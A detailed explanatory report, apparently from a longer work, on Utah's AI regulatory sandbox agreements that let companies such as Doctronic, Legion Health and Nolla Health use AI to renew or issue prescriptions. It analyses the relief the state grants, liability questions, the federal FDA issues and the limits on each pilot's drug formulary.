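# Regulatory sandbox agreements that let AI make clinical decisions under conditions

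## What a regulatory sandbox agreement is

A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which a regulator relaxes some rules for chosen firms, for a limited time and under supervision, to learn how a new product behaves. The US state of Utah runs one for artificial intelligence. Since October 2025, the state has signed contracts under this programme that let private companies' AI systems renew prescriptions and, in one case, write a patient's first prescription. Each contract, which Utah law calls a regulatory mitigation agreement, sets out the rules the state will relax and the conditions the company must meet in return.

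### Why software needs permission to prescribe

A prescription is an order from a licensed practitioner to a pharmacist. In the United States, each state decides who may prescribe. Utah has in recent years extended this authority from physicians to nurse practitioners, psychologists, pharmacists and physician assistants, all of whom hold licences that can be revoked. Software has no licence. Physicians can readily use a program that drafts a note or suggests a diagnosis, because a licensed person still makes the decision. The legal problem arises when a program evaluates a patient's answers and sends the order itself. In *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, the law firm Dinsmore lists first among its legal concerns about Utah's prescription renewals that the system makes clinical judgements and prescribes, which the law reserves for licensed professionals.

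A renewal is a new authorisation to continue a drug that a clinician has already prescribed. Strictly, a refill is a further supply under an authorisation still in force, but companies and officials in Utah often use the word for both. In its proposal to the state, Doctronic, a telehealth company with an AI health assistant, argued for starting with renewals. The proposal is now part of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which is a signed contract despite its title. The company wrote that clinicians often renew long-term drugs without any contact with the patient, or after a standard set of questions. All but five of Utah's counties were short of primary care physicians in at least some areas.

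Doctronic relied on a study that its own founders co-wrote as evidence that its AI could renew prescriptions safely. The study compared the AI with board-certified clinicians in 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. Their leading diagnoses matched in 81% of cases and their treatment plans in 99.2%. Urgent care is a different task from renewing a blood-pressure drug, so the pilot still had to test whether the AI could handle renewals safely.

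### How it differs from a trial, an approval and a licence

*Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox*, from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, describes the sandbox as "a controlled, temporary space" where companies test their tools while the state watches. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) described each agreement as "a controlled test" of safety and governance practices in its response to criticism from the state's medical board. Both phrases borrow from clinical research, which the agreements only partly resemble.

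In a clinical trial, researchers fix a protocol in advance, an ethics committee approves it, and the trial usually compares patients who receive the treatment with patients who do not. Doctronic's contract provides for no comparison group. Physicians check the AI's decisions, and the company reports how often they agree. According to the Office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, the Office and the company also changed what data they collect during the pilot, putting core safety measures first and leaving economic and public-health outcomes for later. This suits a regulator that is still working out what to ask, but it also means we can learn little from the pilot about whether patients fare better than they would have with an ordinary renewal. In its guidance to applicants, *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Office asks companies to publish the rate at which the AI and physicians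 disagree beside the rate at which physicians disagree with one another, which is the nearest thing to a control.

The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a medical device may be sold, and a Utah agreement does not cover that decision. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, pointed out in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) that a state sandbox can waive state requirements but not federal ones. Utah therefore cannot settle by contract whether a prescribing system is a device that needs the FDA's permission.

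A licence gives its holder standing authority to practise in a whole field, and the state normally has to show cause before revoking it. According to the Office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an agreement covers one company, one product and one set of tasks. It initially lasts 12 months. The Office may end it at any time and for any reason, and the company has no property right in it.

### The Office, the learning laboratory and the regulator's consent

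Utah Governor Spencer Cox signed the Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, SB 149, in March 2024, as Government Technology reported. The act confirmed that consumer protection law still applies when a person uses AI, and it required people in regulated occupations to disclose when someone is dealing with AI. It also created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within the state's Department of Commerce.

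The Office runs the sandbox, which the statute names the Artificial Intelligence Learning Laboratory Program. Under the program, the Office has a mandate to study the risks and benefits of AI, find out whether existing rules work, and recommend legislation. It uses the agreements to gather evidence. Any field that Utah regulates is eligible, but medicine dominates because its rules are dense and the software has advanced far beyond what their drafters had in mind.

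An applicant must show technical expertise, enough money to meet its obligations, a plan for monitoring and reducing risks, and a pilot whose scale and length fit those risks. It must also show potential consumer benefits that "may outweigh" the identified risks. This threshold is deliberately modest, since a company that could already prove the benefits would need a sandbox less.

The relief the Office offers can be an exemption from a rule, a cap on penalties, a "cure period" in which a company may fix a breach before any penalty, or a safe harbour for a company that keeps to negotiated standards. Under the current procedure, an applicant first submits a proposal of 2 to 10 pages, then one of 20 to 50 pages or more, which outside reviewers also read. The Office then tries to break the product in a demonstration before the parties settle the contract. Schedule A of the contract sets out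 the relief, and Schedule B contains the company's own long proposal, with confidential material removed, which the company must follow. Much of the safety wording in these agreements therefore began as a company's description of its own product, which the Office and its reviewers then negotiated.

The Office can grant relief from a rule only if the regulator responsible for that rule also signs the agreement. For the prescribing pilots, that regulator is the Division of Professional Licensing (the Division), which enforces Utah's licensing laws. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (the Medical Board) advises the Division but cannot veto an agreement. In a letter of 20 April 2026, the Medical Board complained that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only afterwards (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The Medical Board has since set up a working group on AI, which meets regularly with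 the Office to discuss proposals.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

Doctronic's contract is based on section 13-72-302 of the Utah Code. The later Nolla Health contract is based on section 13-72-401, which is the same section after the Utah Legislature renumbered and revised it through HB 320, *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026). The House passed the bill 69 to 0 and the Senate 28 to 0, according to the Better Utah Institute, and it took effect on 6 May 2026.

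Part of the bill tightens supervision. The Office must now audit each participant regularly while its agreement is in force. Every agreement must specify what the company must disclose to consumers and which reports it must supply for the audits. The head of the regulating agency must enter the agreement, whereas the 2024 text referred only to "relevant agencies".

Other parts give the Office and companies more room:

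- A company could previously obtain one 12-month extension. It can now obtain two, so a pilot may run for three years in all.
- The 2024 text listed the number and types of users, and geographic limits, among the restrictions that an agreement had to specify. The new text offers them as examples of what an agreement "may include".
- Legislators deleted a sentence that obliged the Office to work with participants on benchmarks and to assess outcomes. The Office writes that it and the regulator still approve every benchmark before signing, but the statute no longer contains that sentence.
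- Restitution to users has dropped out of the definition of regulatory mitigation. Patients keep their ordinary remedies in court.

The bill also repealed section 13-72-304, which had required a separate participation agreement. It created the "joint interpretation agreement", in which the Office, the regulator and the company record how an existing law applies to a product but do not set that law aside.

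The changes to the statute's wording all shift its focus from developing AI to using it. The laboratory's purpose was to encourage the "development" of AI in 2024 and is now to encourage its "responsible deployment". Applicants once had to show that they could "develop and test" a technology, but must now show that they can implement and use it, or supervise its use. The new definition of a mitigation agreement refers to permission to use AI despite a law that might impede it, which fairly describes what Doctronic had received just over six months before the bill took effect.

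On 24 November 2026 the Office posted draft language for the 2027 legislative session. Under the draft, AI that takes a clinical action before a clinician reviews it could operate in Utah only under a regulatory mitigation agreement, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). The Office describes the text as "not set in stone".

### The agreements so far

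Utah has announced seven agreements in health care, in this order:

- ElizaChat, December 2024. The company makes an app that schools can offer teenagers for conversations about emotions, relationships and goals. TechBuzz News (2024) published the announcement: if the app strays into therapy, which needs a licence, the company has 30 days to put matters right, and it must pass severe cases to trusted adults.
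- Dentacor, 2025. The company brings dental hygienists to shelters and recovery programmes. According to the Office's *Dentacor* page, a hygienist may diagnose certain conditions from X-rays if the AI reaches the same diagnosis, and any disagreement goes to a dentist.
- Doctronic, October 2025. The AI renews prescriptions from a list of nearly 200 common drugs. The last party signed on 24 October 2025, and the state announced the agreement on 6 January 2026.
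- Legion Health, spring 2026. The AI renews psychiatric maintenance drugs, such as common antidepressants, and nothing else.
- Nolla Health, October 2026. The AI assesses adults with acne that is not severe and prescribes treatments for the skin. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported it as the first pilot of its kind.
- August AI, October 2026. The company's health companion app will authorise routine renewals.
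- Expect Fitness, October 2026. The company's online programme will design exercise and care plans for adult women who need pelvic floor physical therapy.

The state launched the last three together on 5 October 2026. Three days later, August AI and Expect Fitness had not yet started. In late October, the Office's published answers on prescribing and on treatment pathways covered only Doctronic, Legion Health, August AI, Nolla Health and Expect Fitness.

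Utah's concessions have grown with successive agreements. ElizaChat received a grace period for something its app was supposed to avoid. Dentacor's AI needs a hygienist to agree with it. With Doctronic, Utah for the first time let an AI's decision go to a pharmacy before a physician had looked at it, though only after an initial period of physician review. With Nolla, it allowed the same for patients whom no clinician had yet diagnosed.

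Doctronic's initial term ended in October 2026. The Office wrote that any continuation would need a new decision. On 1 December, Nonalgorithmic still described the pilot as running under an agreement, which suggests an extension, but the Office's published answers don't mention one.

### One renewal, from the patient's side

Suppose a Utah resident has no authorised refills left for a cholesterol drug and asks for a renewal through Doctronic's web application. Before the AI continues, the company must give its name and contact details, disclose that the patient is dealing with generative AI, explain how it will use the patient's data, and say where to send complaints to the Office. The patient must acknowledge all this to proceed.

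Next, the patient creates a free account and verifies their identity through an outside service that meets a federal standard for remote identity checks. This is meant to stop one person from collecting several supplies through several accounts. The patient then photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Image-recognition software reads the drug, the dose and the name, and matches the name to the verified identity. If any step fails, the application shows a message that it cannot help and gives an email address for technical support.

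Doctronic then checks that the label is up to date by querying Surescripts, a network that carries electronic prescriptions and patients' medication histories. If there is a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a Utah-licensed clinician. The agreements call this handover "escalation", and a patient can ask for it at any point.

Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026) described a different first step, in which patients pick from a list of their past prescriptions. The list may supplement the photograph or have replaced it. The difference has some legal significance because, under the contract, the AI counts as meeting parts of Utah's telehealth law only if it follows the written steps.

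The AI then confirms the drug, the dose and how the patient takes it, and asks what condition it is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and supplements, recent illness, symptoms relevant to the drug, and whether the patient has had any laboratory tests the drug requires. Most of the information it gets at this stage is reported by the patient. Drug Topics (2026) quoted the objection that a pharmacist can take the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure, but the AI cannot.

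The AI compares the answers with clinical guidelines and either approves the renewal or escalates the case. It may approve a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply of the existing drug but is not allowed to change the treatment. An approved renewal goes to the patient's chosen pharmacy, although in the pilot's first phase a physician checks it beforehand. The charge was $4 when Dinsmore described the service. The prescription carries a physician's name and a notice that an AI system generated it. A pharmacist with doubts can send it back to a Doctronic physician. After a limited number of renewals of the same drug, the patient must see a Utah-licensed clinician, in person or by telehealth, before the AI may renew it again.

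## What the state waives and what law still applies

Schedule A of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Doctronic has two short sections. Section 15 sets out the regulatory relief, and section 16 sets out what Doctronic must do in return. Nearly every clause in both sections has a condition that narrows it.

### The relief, clause by clause

Section 15A lets Doctronic's AI renew a verified prescription for a Utah resident by sending the authorisation to a Utah-licensed pharmacist. It is the only clause in section 15 worded as a permission. In the next three, the Division promises not to take action.

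The central promise, in section 15B, is that the Division will not take enforcement action against Doctronic for "unlawful conduct", the category in Utah's licensing code that includes practising a profession without a licence. The promise covers only the renewals described in Doctronic's proposal and lasts only "so long as Participant abides by the terms of this Agreement". Those terms include all of Schedule B, so in principle a skipped identity check could expose the company to an ordinary case for unlicensed practice. Under the gentler process in section 6, if Doctronic fails in its obligations, the Office may first ask for fuller reports and a corrective plan, and the Division regains its normal powers if the Office finds the plan inadequate. The contract does not settle which provision prevails.

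Section 15C deals with telehealth. Utah legislators wrote the state's telehealth law for human clinicians. The Division will not enforce it against Doctronic if the AI meets a modified set of duties, which section 16A lists:

- Before prescribing, a telehealth provider must obtain and document the patient's relevant history and current symptoms. The AI counts as having done this if it follows the patient workflow in Schedule B.
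- A telehealth provider may not prescribe solely on the basis of a medical history that the patient supplies. The AI counts as obeying this rule, too, if it follows the workflow.
- A telehealth provider must know the medical resources near the patient well enough to make referrals. The AI meets this duty by following the escalation protocols in Schedule B.
- A telehealth provider must keep medical records and make them available to the patient. The AI does not have to.
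- A telehealth provider must hold a licence in good standing. The AI does not need one.

The exceptions leave in place the duty to meet the standards of practice that apply in traditional health care settings. Utah therefore formally holds the AI to a clinician's standard, but it judges much of the AI's compliance by whether the AI followed a procedure that its maker wrote. Because of the exception for records, a patient who later disputes a renewal may have no chart to ask for under the telehealth law, although Doctronic promised in its proposal to log every decision point.

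Each renewal carries a physician's name. Under section 15D, the Division will not pursue a clinician who works for Doctronic for unlawful or unprofessional conduct merely for being the named prescriber. This protection applies only if the clinician has no other part in the renewal and does not deal directly with a patient or another health care provider. The clause lists the conduct rules for nurses, psychologists, physicians, physician assistants and several other professions, but for physicians and physician assistants the signed text cites Title 59, the state's tax code, instead of Title 58. The error probably does little harm, because the clause also cites the general conduct rules that apply to every licensed profession.

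Section 15D therefore protects a physician only if they lend their name and do nothing else. A physician who calls a pharmacist about a doubtful renewal loses that protection and, on a plain reading, so does one who reviews the AI's decision before it goes out. This is reasonable, because a doctor who exercises judgement should answer for it. But the clause also gives a named prescriber who notices a problem a reason to leave it to someone else.

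Finally, section 15E confines all of this to renewals. Doctronic's free health chat and its $39 video visits with physicians get no relief.

### Why this is not a licence

Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to something that is not human (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). Utah's arrangement differs considerably in law from an actual medical licence, though the difference is hard for a patient collecting pills to see.

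The Division agrees not to act on Utah's definition of unlawful conduct, but apart from the permission in section 15A, the agreement does not change that definition. It therefore differs from a licence, which makes its holder's practice lawful. This promise binds only the Division, because the contract preserves the remedies of the state and its subdivisions "other than the Division". The promise ends as soon as either the Office or Doctronic gives notice of termination. Section 3D states that the agreement is not an endorsement or approval of Doctronic's use of AI, and the company may not mention the agreement in its advertising without the Office's written consent.

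### What survives

Doctronic remains subject to every federal, state and local law that the contract does not expressly waive, including laws that change during the pilot. The contract preserves the legal remedies of anyone the AI harms. Doctronic must also obtain any permit it needs from another agency, which would include the FDA.

The contract waives no privacy, cybersecurity or disclosure law. In its client note *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, the law firm Sheppard Mullin pointed to HIPAA, the main federal law on health privacy, and its rule that organisations should use no more patient information than a task needs. The contract is stricter than ordinary privacy law in one respect, because it forbids Doctronic to sell user data or use it for advertising or other commercial purposes, even after removing patients' identities. It is less clear about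 AI training. According to Sheppard Mullin, Doctronic has said publicly that it will not use patient data to train future models, but its proposal, which is part of the contract, describes "feedback loops that incorporate clinical outcomes into AI training protocols". The company may mean pooled results rather than patients' records, but the contract does not define the phrase.

Under section 8, Doctronic must also indemnify the state, holding the Office and the Division harmless from claims and losses that arise from its work under the agreement. This protects public money only as far as Doctronic can pay. Patients get no equivalent guarantee. The contract requires the company to have adequate "financial resources" but does not require it to carry malpractice insurance.

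### When a renewal harms a patient

Suppose a patient taking apixaban, a blood thinner on Doctronic's original list, has developed an undiagnosed stomach ulcer since her last prescription. She answers the AI's questions honestly, the AI approves another 90 days of the drug, and she is hospitalized with internal bleeding. Alan Smith, the family physician who heads the Medical Board, described this danger to the Associated Press.

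Her most obvious claim is against Doctronic, for negligence. She would argue that the company took on a clinician's task and performed it less carefully than a competent clinician would have. The doctor who signs a prescription is ordinarily responsible for it. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford University, said courts have not settled whether a company is responsible for its AI in the same way, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet".

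Even if a court accepted that Doctronic owed the patient a doctor's duty of care, the two sides would argue over what that duty required. Doctronic could again point out that clinicians routinely renew long-term drugs. It could cite the *Policy Memorandum* of 6 May 2026, in which the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote that covering clinicians often work through renewal requests in a queue. The patient's lawyer could cite the same memorandum, because the Office conceded in it that missing information matters most in managing chronic disease, which is the work Doctronic's AI does.

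She could also claim that the software was a defective product. Under strict product liability, she would not have to prove that the company was careless, only that a defect caused her injury. In *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (2026), Etkin and Joralemon describe how this might work when AI advises patients directly. Makers of drugs and devices can usually defend against a claim that they failed to warn a patient by showing that they adequately warned the prescribing clinician. This defence, called the learned intermediary doctrine, loses its basis if no clinician stands between the maker and the patient.

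Etkin and Joralemon set aside Doctronic's renewals as a separate case that raises its own questions about licensing and about corporations practising medicine. If a court did apply their reasoning to Doctronic, the company's legal exposure would grow as the pilot moved from pre-issuance review, in which a physician checks prescriptions before they go out, to retrospective review, in which the physician checks them only afterwards.

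The closest precedent they offer is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which did not involve prescribing. In May 2025, a federal district court in Florida held that an AI chatbot can count as a product in a design-defect claim, despite disclaimers in the company's terms of service. The parties settled in January 2026, before an appeals court could review the ruling. A Utah judge would be free to disagree with this early decision by one trial court.

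The named physician is another possible defendant. Section 15D protects the physician from discipline by the Division, but it does not stop a patient from suing. However, a malpractice claim normally depends on a doctor-patient relationship, and this doctor may never have heard of the patient. Her claim would be stronger if a physician checked the renewal before it went out, because that physician made a decision about her care. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, objects that clinicians remain subject to professional liability while AI health companies try to avoid the equivalent.

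Schedule A does not protect the pharmacist who dispensed the drug. A suit against the state would first have to overcome governmental immunity, and if it succeeded, Doctronic would bear the cost under the indemnity.

### Doctronic's terms of service

Doctronic's terms of service are a further obstacle to all these claims against the company. They disclaim liability for the system, which puts accountability for errors in question, according to Stanford's summary of *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, *JAMA Health Forum*, March 2026). Mello also writes that Utah agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic if the company keeps to the contract. Doctors normally face both professional discipline and lawsuits. Because the agreement suspends professional discipline for Doctronic, any limit on lawsuits is more serious.

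Seven weeks later, the Office raised the same objection in its memorandum. The Office had found a clause in section 8.2 of the terms stating that Doctronic "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The same section stated that the service creates no doctor–patient relationship and capped damages for each claim at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. At $4 a renewal, a patient who renewed one drug every month would pay $24 in six months, so the cap would have been $200 for most patients.

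The Office wrote that these terms did not fit the pilot, in which Doctronic was "as a functional matter" exercising the clinical judgement that exposes doctors to malpractice claims. It proposed that Doctronic delete the malpractice clause without replacing it, stop denying a doctor–patient relationship where the AI renews prescriptions, and lift the damages cap for claims about renewals. Several related disclaimers needed similar changes.

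Doctronic's October 2025 contract with the state provides that "nothing in this Agreement prevents" a harmed user from seeking a remedy. Doctronic therefore cannot use that contract as a defence, but the wording does not stop it from relying on its separate agreement with the user.

Doctronic has said it carries a malpractice policy covering the AI (Fortune, 2026). But a liability policy pays only when the insured is liable, so if a court had upheld the disclaimer, the insurer might have owed nothing.

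By October 2026, the Office had written its objection into at least one company's agreement. Section 6B of Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* and Magic Health, which trades as Nolla Health, bars user agreements that "disclaim, limit, restrict, or exclude" the company's liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. Nolla must also submit its terms to the Office for review before it opens to customers.

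The Nolla contract also has a weaker clause on remedies than the Doctronic contract. Doctronic's preserves remedies for anyone "harmed", while Nolla's refers to people who are "physically harmed" and makes an exception for matters "related to the relief granted". Nolla's clause does not take away anyone else's right to sue, but a patient whose loss was financial or psychological could not rely on it.

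### Is the software a medical device?

The FDA regulates some software as a medical device, but the 21st Century Cures Act exempts certain programs that support a clinician's decision. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, argues that software that renews prescriptions by itself meets the definition of a device under the FDA's own guidance. The exemption would be hard to claim once physicians stop checking renewals in advance. Etkin and Joralemon note that the FDA's revised guidance on decision support, issued in January 2026, assumes that clinicians supervise the AI.

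Utah and Doctronic reply that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. This argument is stronger on who may prescribe than on whether a program is a device. A state can license a surgeon without deciding whether the surgeon's laser is safe to sell. But the traditional split, in which states regulate practitioners and the FDA regulates devices, fits badly when the same program is both. Bressman thinks generative AI resembles a human practitioner more than a device, and he would prefer a licensing system with national standards. Some lawyers question how far the FDA's authority extends over devices that can do a doctor's job, as Law360 reported in *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*.

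Doctronic's executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission. "We try not to get too deep into the weeds on the regulatory side," said Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder.

### Can software be a licensed prescriber?

The other federal problem comes from section 503(b) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A pharmacy may dispense a prescription drug only on the prescription of a "practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug", and Utah has not licensed the AI.

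Doctronic might argue that the physician named on the prescription is the licensed practitioner. This is plausible while a physician checks each renewal first, but much less so once those checks end and the physician may know nothing about the prescription. The argument is also in some tension with section 15D, because Utah protects the named prescriber only if that person does nothing beyond being named. It becomes harder to describe the prescription as the physician's own the more strictly the physician keeps to that role.

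In January 2025, a member of the US House of Representatives introduced H.R. 238, the *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025), a bill that would add AI to the definition of a licensed practitioner on two conditions. According to the text in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, a state must have authorised the AI "pursuant to a statute" to prescribe the drug, and the FDA must have approved, cleared or otherwise authorised the AI through one of its procedures for devices or emergency use.

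Doctronic's AI would not qualify under the bill today, because the FDA has authorised no AI chatbot. It is unclear whether it meets the state condition. Utah's statute lets the Office sign agreements that relax rules, but a court might not treat such an agreement as authority to prescribe "pursuant to a statute". The bill would thus give AI prescribers a lawful route, but a state could no longer allow them without the FDA, as Utah has done.

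Bressman reads the bill as a sign that, until Congress passes it, the law is at least unsettled. Its drafters said it was meant to "clarify" that AI can qualify, which leaves supporters some room to argue that the law already allows this. In late July 2026 the bill was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *Healthy Technology Act of 2025*. It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

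### What the FDA has said

The FDA has taken no public action against Utah's pilots. In July 2026 a spokesperson told the Associated Press that the agency was "committed to encouraging medical innovation" while keeping safety central to its decisions. The AP described the FDA's approach as hands-off.

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to the law firm Covington (2026), the paper ranks risk on two scales: how strongly the software directs or takes an action, and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The FDA placed fully autonomous functions "such as prescribing medication" at the top of the first scale, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). Since the FDA lists prescribing among the functions of a medical device, it evidently does not regard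 AI prescribing as solely the practice of medicine. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product reaches the market in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards, a trade-off similar to Utah's.

The paper has no legal force. It is neither draft nor final guidance, as Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target*, and it consists largely of 26 questions for public comment. Groups representing health care providers used the consultation to ask the FDA to make developers responsible for the safety and performance of their tools, according to Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. The comment period closed on 19 October. In early November, with hundreds of comments in hand, the agency still planned to develop a policy, Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative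 AI in medtech?*

Private parties cannot enforce the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, so the federal question may stay open until the FDA acts. Public Citizen (2026) quoted an article warning that "nothing will happen" if the agency does not act against Doctronic. The company's position is less secure with the FDA than with Utah, where the Division put its promise in writing. The FDA has promised nothing, so it could change its mind without breaking an agreement.

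## Limits on which drugs, patients and decisions the AI may handle

Doctronic's AI may renew only the drugs on a closed list, the formulary, in Schedule C of its contract. Each of Utah's clinical pilots has limits of this kind, which are its first safeguard because they apply before the AI sees any cases. Physician review and escalation work only if a person or a program notices that a particular patient is at risk. A formulary without opioids prevents the AI from causing an opioid overdose, however badly it judges a patient, as long as the software reliably enforces the list.

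The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy is less willing to test uses of AI where a wrong answer could cause more serious, less reversible harm. So far, it has excluded emergency care, patients in unstable condition and all controlled substances from the pilots. Controlled substances are drugs, such as opioids and stimulants, that the law restricts because people may abuse them.

### Drugs, patients and decisions

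A limit on drugs is the easiest to enforce, since a drug is either on the list or not. It caps the harm that a mistaken approval can do, but only roughly, because a drug's risk depends on the patient. Ibuprofen, for example, is a mild painkiller for most adults but is hazardous for someone with failing kidneys.

The agreements therefore also limit which patients the AI may treat. These limits are harder to enforce because the AI usually has to ask to find out whether a patient is pregnant, for example, or has become manic.

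Finally, the agreements limit what the AI may decide. When it renews a drug at the same dose, it relies on a human clinician's earlier diagnosis, and the patient has usually taken the drug without serious trouble. With a first prescription, the AI has neither advantage. But an AI restricted to renewals can still mistakenly continue a drug that the patient should stop. Doctronic's AI, for example, cannot double a dose, but it can supply another 90 days of a dose that has become too high.

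### The agreements compared

The Office's briefing on Legion Health contrasts that company's "narrowly tailored" agreement with Doctronic's wide formulary. August AI's pilot also allows only renewals. Nolla Health and Expect Fitness have what the Office calls care pathway pilots, in which the AI assesses a patient's condition and starts treatment. The prescribing pilots' formularies range from roughly 20 to 200 drugs.

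| Company | Drugs or treatments | Patients | What the AI may decide | What is ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | 192 listed drugs at signing, from asthma inhalers to antidepressants | Utah residents with a verified existing prescription | Renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days | Controlled substances, new prescriptions, any change of treatment |
| Legion Health | Psychiatric maintenance drugs, such as common antidepressants | People already taking such a drug, without suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or a pregnancy | Renewal at the same dose | Controlled substances, benzodiazepines, antipsychotics, new prescriptions, dose changes |
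| August AI | Maintenance drugs on the company's own list | People with a stable existing prescription | Renewal at the same dose and frequency | Controlled substances, new prescriptions, changes of dose or frequency |
| Nolla Health | Acne treatments for the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid | Adults whose acne is not severe and who are not pregnant or breastfeeding | Diagnosis, first prescription and renewal | All oral drugs, including isotretinoin and hormones |
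| Expect Fitness | Conservative physical therapy exercises | Adult women who need pelvic floor therapy | Assessment, symptom screening, exercise and care plans | Any other treatment |

*Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026), a local television report, describes the Expect Fitness pilot as postpartum physical therapy. The state describes the pilot more broadly and does not limit it to patients who have recently given birth.

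Utah has given Nolla's AI the most authority to decide, but over the narrowest range of drugs and patients. ASCO AI in Oncology reported that the AI works from facial images and structured clinical data and can select only from preapproved treatment pathways. It must turn away or escalate patients who have impaired organs, a known reason to avoid the drugs, or a score above 3.5 on the Investigator Global Assessment, an acne severity scale that commonly runs from 0 to 4. If the AI is wrong about an eligible patient, the most likely result is irritated skin or a few wasted months, though it could also mistake another skin disease for acne.

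Doctronic's agreement, by contrast, lets the AI make only one kind of decision, but about a very wide range of drugs, and it restricts patients very little. It sets no minimum age and does not specify how recent the last prescription must be. It limits the number of renewals before a patient must see a clinician, but gives no figure.

The limits on patients differ between agreements, and pregnancy is one example. Nolla's AI may not prescribe an acne cream to a pregnant woman. Doctronic's contract has no explicit rule on pregnancy, although its formulary includes lisinopril and losartan, two blood-pressure drugs whose federal labels warn that they can injure or kill a fetus. Doctronic's AI must ask about new medical events and may well escalate a pregnant patient's case, but that depends on the patient's answer and the AI's judgement. The Office's memorandum of 6 May 2026 lists a recent pregnancy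 among the facts that patients might not volunteer.

There is a similar gap for antidepressants. Doctronic's formulary includes sertraline, fluoxetine and escitalopram. According to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*, the state set tighter psychiatric restrictions for Legion. Legion's agreement requires that a patient with signs of mania go to a human, while Doctronic's contract has only general wording about complexity and a patient's clinical status. The contract also doesn't require Doctronic to find out whether Legion's AI has already turned the patient away.

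### Is Doctronic's list low-risk?

Doctronic's chief executive, Matt Pavelle, said the company had been "very conservative" with its first formulary and planned to add drugs later, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The law firm Hooper Lundy wrote that the pilot excluded "high-risk medications". In its memorandum, the Office described the formulary as common maintenance drugs and wrote that it "explicitly excludes" controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

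Much of Schedule C fits these descriptions. Dozens of its 192 entries are available to Americans without a prescription, such as vitamins, laxatives and hay fever tablets. It contains no antibiotics. It also leaves out warfarin, lithium, digoxin, methotrexate and insulin, which are some of the most dangerous common drugs because a small error or a missed test can kill.

However, the list also included the anticoagulants apixaban and rivaroxaban and the antiplatelet drugs clopidogrel and ticagrelor, all of which prevent blood clots but can cause fatal bleeding. It included flecainide, which treats an irregular heartbeat but can cause a dangerous one. The most dangerous drug on a formulary determines the worst possible harm, so including two dozen vitamins and laxatives does not offset the risk from flecainide.

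The ban on controlled substances excludes opioids but allows many other painkillers. The schedule lists about 50 entries under "Inflammation/Pain", though this class also covers inhalers and allergy drugs. Nine are ibuprofen-type anti-inflammatory painkillers, including celecoxib. These drugs raise the risk of bleeding in patients who take blood thinners, which the AI may also renew, so it must rely on its interaction check to catch the dangerous combination.

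The class also included a headache drug that combines acetaminophen, caffeine and butalbital, a barbiturate that can cause dependence. Federal rules have long exempted many products that combine butalbital with acetaminophen from the controls on barbiturates, which may be how the drug passed a filter for controlled substances. But the Office had promised to exclude addictive drugs too, writing on its page about the pilot that the AI would not handle "controlled or addictive substances".

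The Office's statement about laboratory monitoring is harder to defend. The list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, and metformin, a diabetes drug, and clinicians routinely order blood tests for patients taking either one. Earlier in the same memorandum, the Office named kidney tests as relevant to metformin and gave thyroid tests as another example of useful information in a patient's record. Doctronic's workflow also has the AI ask whether patients have completed "appropriate surveillance laboratory tests", which would be unnecessary if no drug on the list required any.

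The schedule also does not confirm that injectables are excluded. It gives each drug's generic name, class and one or two diagnoses, but no dose or strength, and it rarely specifies a form. It lists medroxyprogesterone as a contraceptive, and women in the United States who use the drug for this purpose normally get it by injection.

Some drugs on the list are hardly maintenance drugs, including a cough-and-cold mixture and loperamide, which treats diarrhoea. Yet in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce assured the Medical Board that the AI renews only drugs for "specific chronic conditions". The list also includes ketorolac, a strong painkiller. The federal label for ketorolac tablets limits treatment to five days because of the risk of bleeding and kidney damage, but the shortest renewal the AI can issue is 30 days.

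The contract requires the number of renewals for each drug to follow the accepted standard of care. For ketorolac tablets that number should be zero, and a competent system would refuse a request to renew them. But the patient's safety would then depend on the AI's judgement, which a formulary is meant to make unnecessary.

### How clinicians vetted the list

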